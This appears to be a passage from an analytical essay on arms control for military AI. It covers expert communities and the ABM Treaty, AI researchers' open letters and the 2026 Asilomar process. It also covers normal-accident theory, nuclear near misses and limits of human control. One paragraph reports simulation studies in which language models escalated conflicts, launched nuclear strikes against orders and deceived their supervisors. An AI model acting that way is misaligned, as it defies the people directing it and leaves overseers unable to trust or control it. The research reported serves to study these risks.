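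Several members of the community entered government under President Kennedy. Jerome Wiesner became his science adviser, and others went to the Pentagon. In 1961 Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to oppose a nationwide missile defence. In January 1967 President Johnson asked his current and former science advisers and the Pentagon's research chiefs whether such a system could protect Americans from a Soviet attack, and all of them said it could not.

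American scientists also made their case to Soviet colleagues, mainly at the Pugwash Conferences, which scientists from both blocs had attended since 1957. At a meeting in India in 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence, but the Soviet scientists were sceptical. When Robert McNamara made the argument to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin saw nothing wrong with weapons that protected people. But a year later the Soviet Union agreed to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive systems. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

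There are good records of who belonged to the American community, what they wrote, which posts they held and when they met Soviet scientists, but Adler's claim that their ideas changed Soviet policy is an inference. It fits the timing, since Moscow changed its position after years of such meetings. But Adler published just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when historians had seen little of its archives, and both governments had other reasons to sign.

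### Why the superpowers might have signed anyway

Missile defence was expensive and easy to defeat. In 1967 Robert McNamara spoke of $40 billion for a nationwide American system, which the Soviet Union could have overcome for much less by adding warheads and decoys. Strategic parity also mattered, because by about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles and could agree to limits without accepting inferiority. It also had reason to fear American technology in a race to build defences. In the United States, residents of several cities protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and in August 1969 President Nixon's Safeguard system survived in the Senate only on a tied vote.

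These explanations are compatible with Adler's. Robert McNamara said that money was not the real problem, because the Soviet Union would be able to penetrate the shield whatever it cost, and he got that judgement from experts. Many of the same experts also wanted to stop the deployment of multiple warheads, which let one missile hit several targets, but they were much less successful. They had similar access to officials and a similar argument, since such warheads make a first strike more tempting. But the United States was ahead in this technology, and the agreements of 1972 did not restrict it. Both sides added thousands of warheads over the following decade. The experts got their way on the shield, which probably would not have worked, but not on multiple warheads, which did. This fits Lamberth and Scharre's conclusion that states mostly give up weapons of limited value.

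The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States left in June 2002. President George W. Bush had given the required six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against small missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Haas suggests that cooperation can continue after the balance of power that produced it has changed, once the experts' ideas have become established in institutions. The treaty did outlast the Soviet Union by a decade, but the many arms control experts who opposed the withdrawal could not prevent it.

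### The AI researchers' letters

AI researchers began to campaign against autonomous weapons in the mid-2010s, and Maas cites two of their letters. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the member states of the CCW. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare", asked governments to prevent an arms race and offered their engineers' technical advice. The CCW's new expert group was due to meet for the first time on the day the letter came out, but it did not meet until November because some states had not paid their dues.

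In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's software to identify objects in drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to cancel the contract. Two months later Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons in February 2025.

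The signatories of both letters had recognised expertise and a common moral objection, which meets Haas's first condition, but they met the others less well. The founders asked governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", without naming a specific limit or explaining how it would make war less likely. The American strategists, by contrast, could tell a president that a specific system would make the country less safe. The Google employees made a precise demand and quickly got what they wanted, but they made it to their employer. When one company refuses, the armed forces still want the software and can buy it from another.

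Governments may also feel they need outside theorists less than they did in 1960. Commanders have seen in drone warfare what autonomy adds, and will trust that evidence over a scientist's model. Haas's mechanism seems more promising for AI in nuclear command, where nobody has wartime experience to draw on.

### Commercial interests

Another difficulty, Eoin McNamara argues, is that AI experts are more closely aligned with commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. Private companies also have far more say over what counts as safe AI than they ever had over nuclear weapons. Huge financial interests might compromise some experts and distort the debate.

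Maas still thinks experts can matter. Prominent developers have warned the public about AI, much as nuclear scientists did about the bomb from the 1940s on. Experts also cast doubt on the voluntary guidelines that the Biden administration first preferred, and he believes their doubts contributed to the binding safety rules it ordered in October 2023. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

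Nuclear scientists were more independent than AI researchers are, but the difference is easy to overstate. The weapons laboratories had budgets to protect, and the physicist Edward Teller campaigned for missile defence and against a ban on nuclear tests. Company employees can also be independent. Haas mentions corporate atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings even though these went against their firm's immediate economic needs. Doing the same is especially hard for AI researchers, because many own shares in the company whose products they would have to restrict.

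### The calls of 2026

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research, because diplomats cannot define the risks of these systems without their help. They point to experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play the leaders of fictional countries in a simulation. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders. Results like these could provide the shared causal beliefs that the open letters lacked. They come from simulations, as did much of what the nuclear strategists knew. The models tested are now old, so researchers would have to keep repeating the experiments on newer ones.

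Fujimoto and Benz cite Adler and Haas, and want to widen the epistemic community to include military strategists, diplomats and civilian leaders. They suggest that AI models could also take part, to help adversaries manage conflicting aims. This suggestion is in tension with their own evidence, since the experiments by Xu and colleagues also showed models deceiving their supervisors. More practically, they propose regular meetings between the disciplines, modelled on Pugwash, and openness measures to build confidence between rivals. They concede that the time for formal limits "may not be now".

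In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue for acting before a technology takes a military form or spreads too widely to restrict. They are nonproliferation specialists at the James Martin Center in California, which brought together more than 100 experts from governments, universities, US national laboratories and the AI industry at Asilomar in April 2026. The center chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safeguards for research on recombinant DNA. Shaw and colleagues hope to give AI developers, governments and weapons experts a permanent forum, since each group sees only part of the problem.

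The 1975 precedent offers a quicker route than Adler's. The biologists could restrain their own experiments, and AI companies can likewise decide how to release a model without waiting for a treaty. Shaw and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations. They report that several states and leading AI companies support a continuing process, but that many firms and investors do not see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

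The organisers have published seven principles. One is a definite demand that people keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Others, such as that AI "must protect human survival", are too general to guide a negotiator. The process covers only nuclear and biological dangers, so it would do little about autonomous weapons on an ordinary battlefield. A second conference will follow in April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research as a partner. Shaw and colleagues want participants from around the world and warn that a process run by Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. They do not mention China or Russia, although the Soviet side was essential to Adler's account.

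Contacts between the AI and nuclear policy fields are growing. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, mentions a July 2026 panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems, where an OpenAI representative sat with nuclear policy specialists and two Nobel laureates. But people with the relevant knowledge do not all want arms control. Dodge and Hochberg call it a disastrous mistake, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. A government that dislikes limits can find qualified people to support it, as supporters of missile defence could in the 1960s.

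### Maas's return to the question

Maas returns to expert communities in his open-access 2025 book. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, a joking interview with himself, he says one of the book's questions is what prospects an expert-led community has of "midwifing" arms control agreements for military AI. The book's general argument, according to LawAI's *OUP Book*, a summary from the institute where he works, is that rules for AI must adapt to changes in the technology's uses, in international law and in the politics of the institutions involved.

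In 2019 Maas stated that organised experts can catalyse arms control. His later open question about their prospects sounds more tentative, but it is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because it comes from a playful list of the book's topics. He also argues in the interview that governance can work without a single worldwide treaty, and that the political conditions for controlling a technology have often shifted suddenly. This gives experts a reason to prepare proposals that no government yet wants. Schelling and Halperin, for example, published theirs eleven years before the ABM Treaty.

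In 1949 the scientists on the US Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman overruled them. In one of the book's footnotes, Maas considers whether the Soviet Union would have built one even if the United States had held back, because the Soviet programme seems to have relied on independent breakthroughs. If so, the American scientists could not have prevented the weapon just by persuading Truman.

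## Whether human control can prevent accidents with military AI

Many governments in the CCW talks want a rule that people must keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons. Maas's third lesson is that such a rule would leave many military AI systems prone to serious accidents, because these accidents arise from how the whole system behaves, including the people in it. He objects to treating people's presence as a guarantee against accidents, but he does not want to remove them.

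Governments also disagree about what guaranteeing "meaningful human control" would mean. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in Geneva, and by 2016 all parties were using it to mean different things, according to the Carnegie Council's *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?* Some generals thought it was enough for a responsible commander to have chosen to deploy the weapon. Under stricter versions, an operator approves each attack (a human "in the loop") or supervises the weapon and can stop it ("on the loop").

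### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he uses "normal" to mean that such an accident can happen even if every part is ordinary and nobody has been especially careless, not that it happens often.

Two conditions make such accidents inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee or directly observe. For example, two pumps that seem unrelated may fail together because they share a power supply. The other is tight coupling, which means that one event leads straight to the next, with no time for anyone to step in. A university is complex, but most of its problems can wait. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to see what is wrong. A nuclear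 power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

These conditions also require managers to do conflicting things. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, because small faults spread quickly, while complexity requires leaving decisions to the people on the spot, who have the best chance of working out what is happening. Extra safeguards may not help, since each alarm or backup adds parts that can fail or interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the disaster.

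Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, defer to experienced people whatever their rank, and learn from small failures. On this view, good management can keep even a complex, tightly coupled system safe.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

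In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to test the two theories on American nuclear forces. He found a long series of close calls, even though these forces had money, discipline, backup systems and an obvious reason to be careful, all of which should have favored the high-reliability view.

One nuclear near miss began with a safeguard, a sabotage alarm. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stopped them before take-off.

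The accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, shows how several safeguards can fail together. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), in 1958 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", partly because four separate mechanisms had to operate before a bomb could explode. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in flight and released two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly four megatons.

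In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) describes the first bomb's fall. Its arming pin had to be pulled sideways, which the crew could do from the cockpit with a cord, but the aircraft twisted as it broke up and pulled the pin out. A generator then supplied power as the bomb fell from the bay. Pressure switches responded to the loss of height, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal. The bomb did not explode because one switch, controlled by the crew from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for these components, knew of about thirty other incidents in which that kind of switch had operated by accident.

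The second bomb fell without its parachute opening, so its high-voltage battery never came on. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts inside.

The officials had treated their safeguards as if each would fail independently. If four safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all four will fail together one time in a hundred million. But if a crash disables three at once, the chance of an explosion is one in a hundred. These figures are illustrative, but the breakup at Goldsboro did disable several safeguards at once.

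Perrow's theory does not explain everything about the accident. The Air Force was already removing the cords from this family of bombs, so it knew of at least one weakness and could fix it. The last switch also worked, and Wellerstein quotes a Sandia engineer's remark that some people could say the bomb had worked as designed. He adds that today's weapons are much safer. But improvement was slow. In the mid-1970s Sandia still found four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, and senior officials were content with more studies because there had not yet been an accidental nuclear explosion.

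### From nuclear weapons to AI

In his 2018 accident paper, Maas argues that AI meets both of Perrow's conditions. Ordinary software has an estimated 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. Machine learning adds networks whose behaviour nobody can formally verify or test in every situation. A wrong output may come from a faulty sensor, biased training data, a virus or an enemy's deliberate deception, and operators may be unable to tell which. They may also fail to recognise a near-accident and so miss the chance to learn from it. AI systems can also act faster than an accident unfolds in a nuclear reactor.

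Maas accepts that the danger is smaller in two settings. A judge who receives an algorithm's sentencing advice has time to question it, so the human in the loop is a real safeguard. In hospitals and transport, everyone wants safe systems and has reason to share reports of failures. Neither condition holds in battle, where enemies feed each other false information and armed forces keep their failures secret.

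Paul Scharre's idea of a "flash war" combines these problems. Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with autonomous boats. One boat turns towards a foreign boat to identify it. The foreign boat's software classifies the turn as an attack and switches on its targeting radar. The first boat's software treats targeting radar as a hostile act and fires. Nearby boats join in, and a battle is under way within seconds. Both programs have followed their rules, but neither navy could have tested its software against the other's because both kept theirs secret. Officers on each side see an attack that the other side seems to have started.

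The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on one exchange helped stop the fall, but no one can impose such a pause on two navies. A flash war remains hypothetical, and the boats' commanders could still refuse to escalate after the first exchange of fire.

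### Time, understanding and trust

An operator may have too little time to exercise control. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) gives the example of the American Patriot air defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. One Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an aircraft. They fired, and killed both airmen in what turned out to be a British Tornado. Patriots caused three friendly fire incidents in only twelve engagements.

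AI-assisted campaigns put similar pressure on the people who choose targets. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, using AI to help find and sort them. That is an average of about one every four minutes. Many teams worked at once, so the rate is not a measure of how long anyone spent on each target, but senior officers would have had little time to review every one.

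Even with more time, people may not understand the system's output. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. According to Ding, the display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so the operators had to compare readings in their heads. The system may also have given the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing elsewhere, without alerting the crew.

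Investigators could at least reconstruct what Aegis had recorded. Machine learning makes an investigation harder, because even a system's designers may be unable to explain its output. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, add that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a system on, and that corrupted training data could distort its advice without anyone noticing. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders deciding whether to go to war may defer more readily to a language model's statistical predictions because fluent answers can look like careful judgement. The concern is reasonable, but they do not measure how often this happens.

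Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained soldiers. But they suggest that a short introductory course could make operators more confident without improving their judgement.

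In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to verify every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, human approval offered almost no protection against the system's mistakes.

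A rule that requires only a human signature could even make matters worse. Maas borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator whose main function is to take the blame after an accident, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

### The case for relying on people

No nuclear close call has ended in nuclear war, and individuals deserve some of the credit. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. His judgement is a strong argument for keeping people in such posts. But Petrov had minutes to think and a good reason to doubt the system, and an operator whose system is faster or gives more convincing warnings may have neither.

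The absence of war is weak evidence for either theory of accidents, because supporters of high reliability can attribute it to safeguards and Perrow's supporters to luck. Sagan's cases show that careful organisations still had dangerous failures, but they don't show how close any of those failures came to causing a war.

Some safety engineers reject the choice between the two theories. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson write that Perrow is needlessly pessimistic and that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex systems. They want engineers to design the whole system for safety, including its organisation.

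Ding's cases support this. An engineer on the Aegis project had pressed for a display of changes in altitude, but the Navy discussed the software requirements with the contractor only once, in a meeting that lasted a few hours. Exercises had already shown that the Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe. Ding therefore blames a software procurement process that lets users comment only when it is too late to change the design. He cites Maas's accident paper as an example of the normal-accident approach, which he finds incomplete.

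Ding concedes that one Patriot accident fits Perrow's theory, because radars working close together had produced false missile tracks that were hard to foresee. Better development would therefore prevent some accidents but not others. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) similarly concludes that rigorous testing reduces errors, but that error-free software is unrealistic outside very narrow uses. Ding's argument weakens Maas's claim that such accidents are inevitable. But it strengthens the case against relying on the operator, because the important mistakes in Ding's examples were made years before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

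Human control looks most secure in nuclear launch decisions. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life to a machine. A US law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority to start a nuclear attack. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

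In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) find that few states seem interested in automating nuclear launch decisions, although the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to retaliate if an attack cut off its leaders. They also doubt that autonomous weapons alone could soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. Killing that many people would take far more armed drones than manufacturers now produce, and states already have deadlier weapons.

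They are more worried about AI around nuclear weapons. It could generate a false warning, help hackers attack command systems, spread disinformation in a crisis, or track the submarines a country relies on to retaliate. In each case a person would still decide whether to launch, but with worse information or under greater pressure. The promise Biden and Xi made would not remove any of these dangers, and it was easy to make because neither wanted what it forbids. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people must control nuclear decisions, but none on which steps before a launch this covers.

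### Rules that do not depend on the operator

If human control is necessary but insufficient, states also need rules that make failures slower, smaller or easier to understand. Maas suggests limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside the conditions its designers built it for. He also wants armed forces to use a variety of systems, so that one flaw does not disable them all, and to share reports of accidents. It is hard to imagine rivals sharing these reports, but allies could.

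*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes moving human judgement to an earlier stage. A commander would set the mission, the acceptable risk and the fail-safes, and the machine would act within limits that testers had certified. This is more realistic than asking someone to supervise every split-second action, and it resembles how officers already take responsibility for subordinates. But it depends on the tests having covered the situations that arise, and testers cannot reproduce an encounter with an unknown enemy system.

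Rivals could reduce that danger by agreeing on rules of behaviour. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on autonomous vehicles modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft operating close together. In the boat example, both navies might program their vessels to keep a minimum distance and to withdraw, rather than fire, when a foreign radar locks on.

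Such restraint puts a force at a disadvantage, since a boat that withdraws may lose to one that shoots. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a European policy paper, therefore argues that requirements for human control make strategic sense only alongside international commitments that others can verify. This argument is persuasive for fast combat between well-matched forces, but less so for nuclear weapons, where a country can sometimes slow its decisions on its own. If its submarines can survive a first strike, it does not need to launch on warning, and its leaders can wait to see whether an alarm is real.
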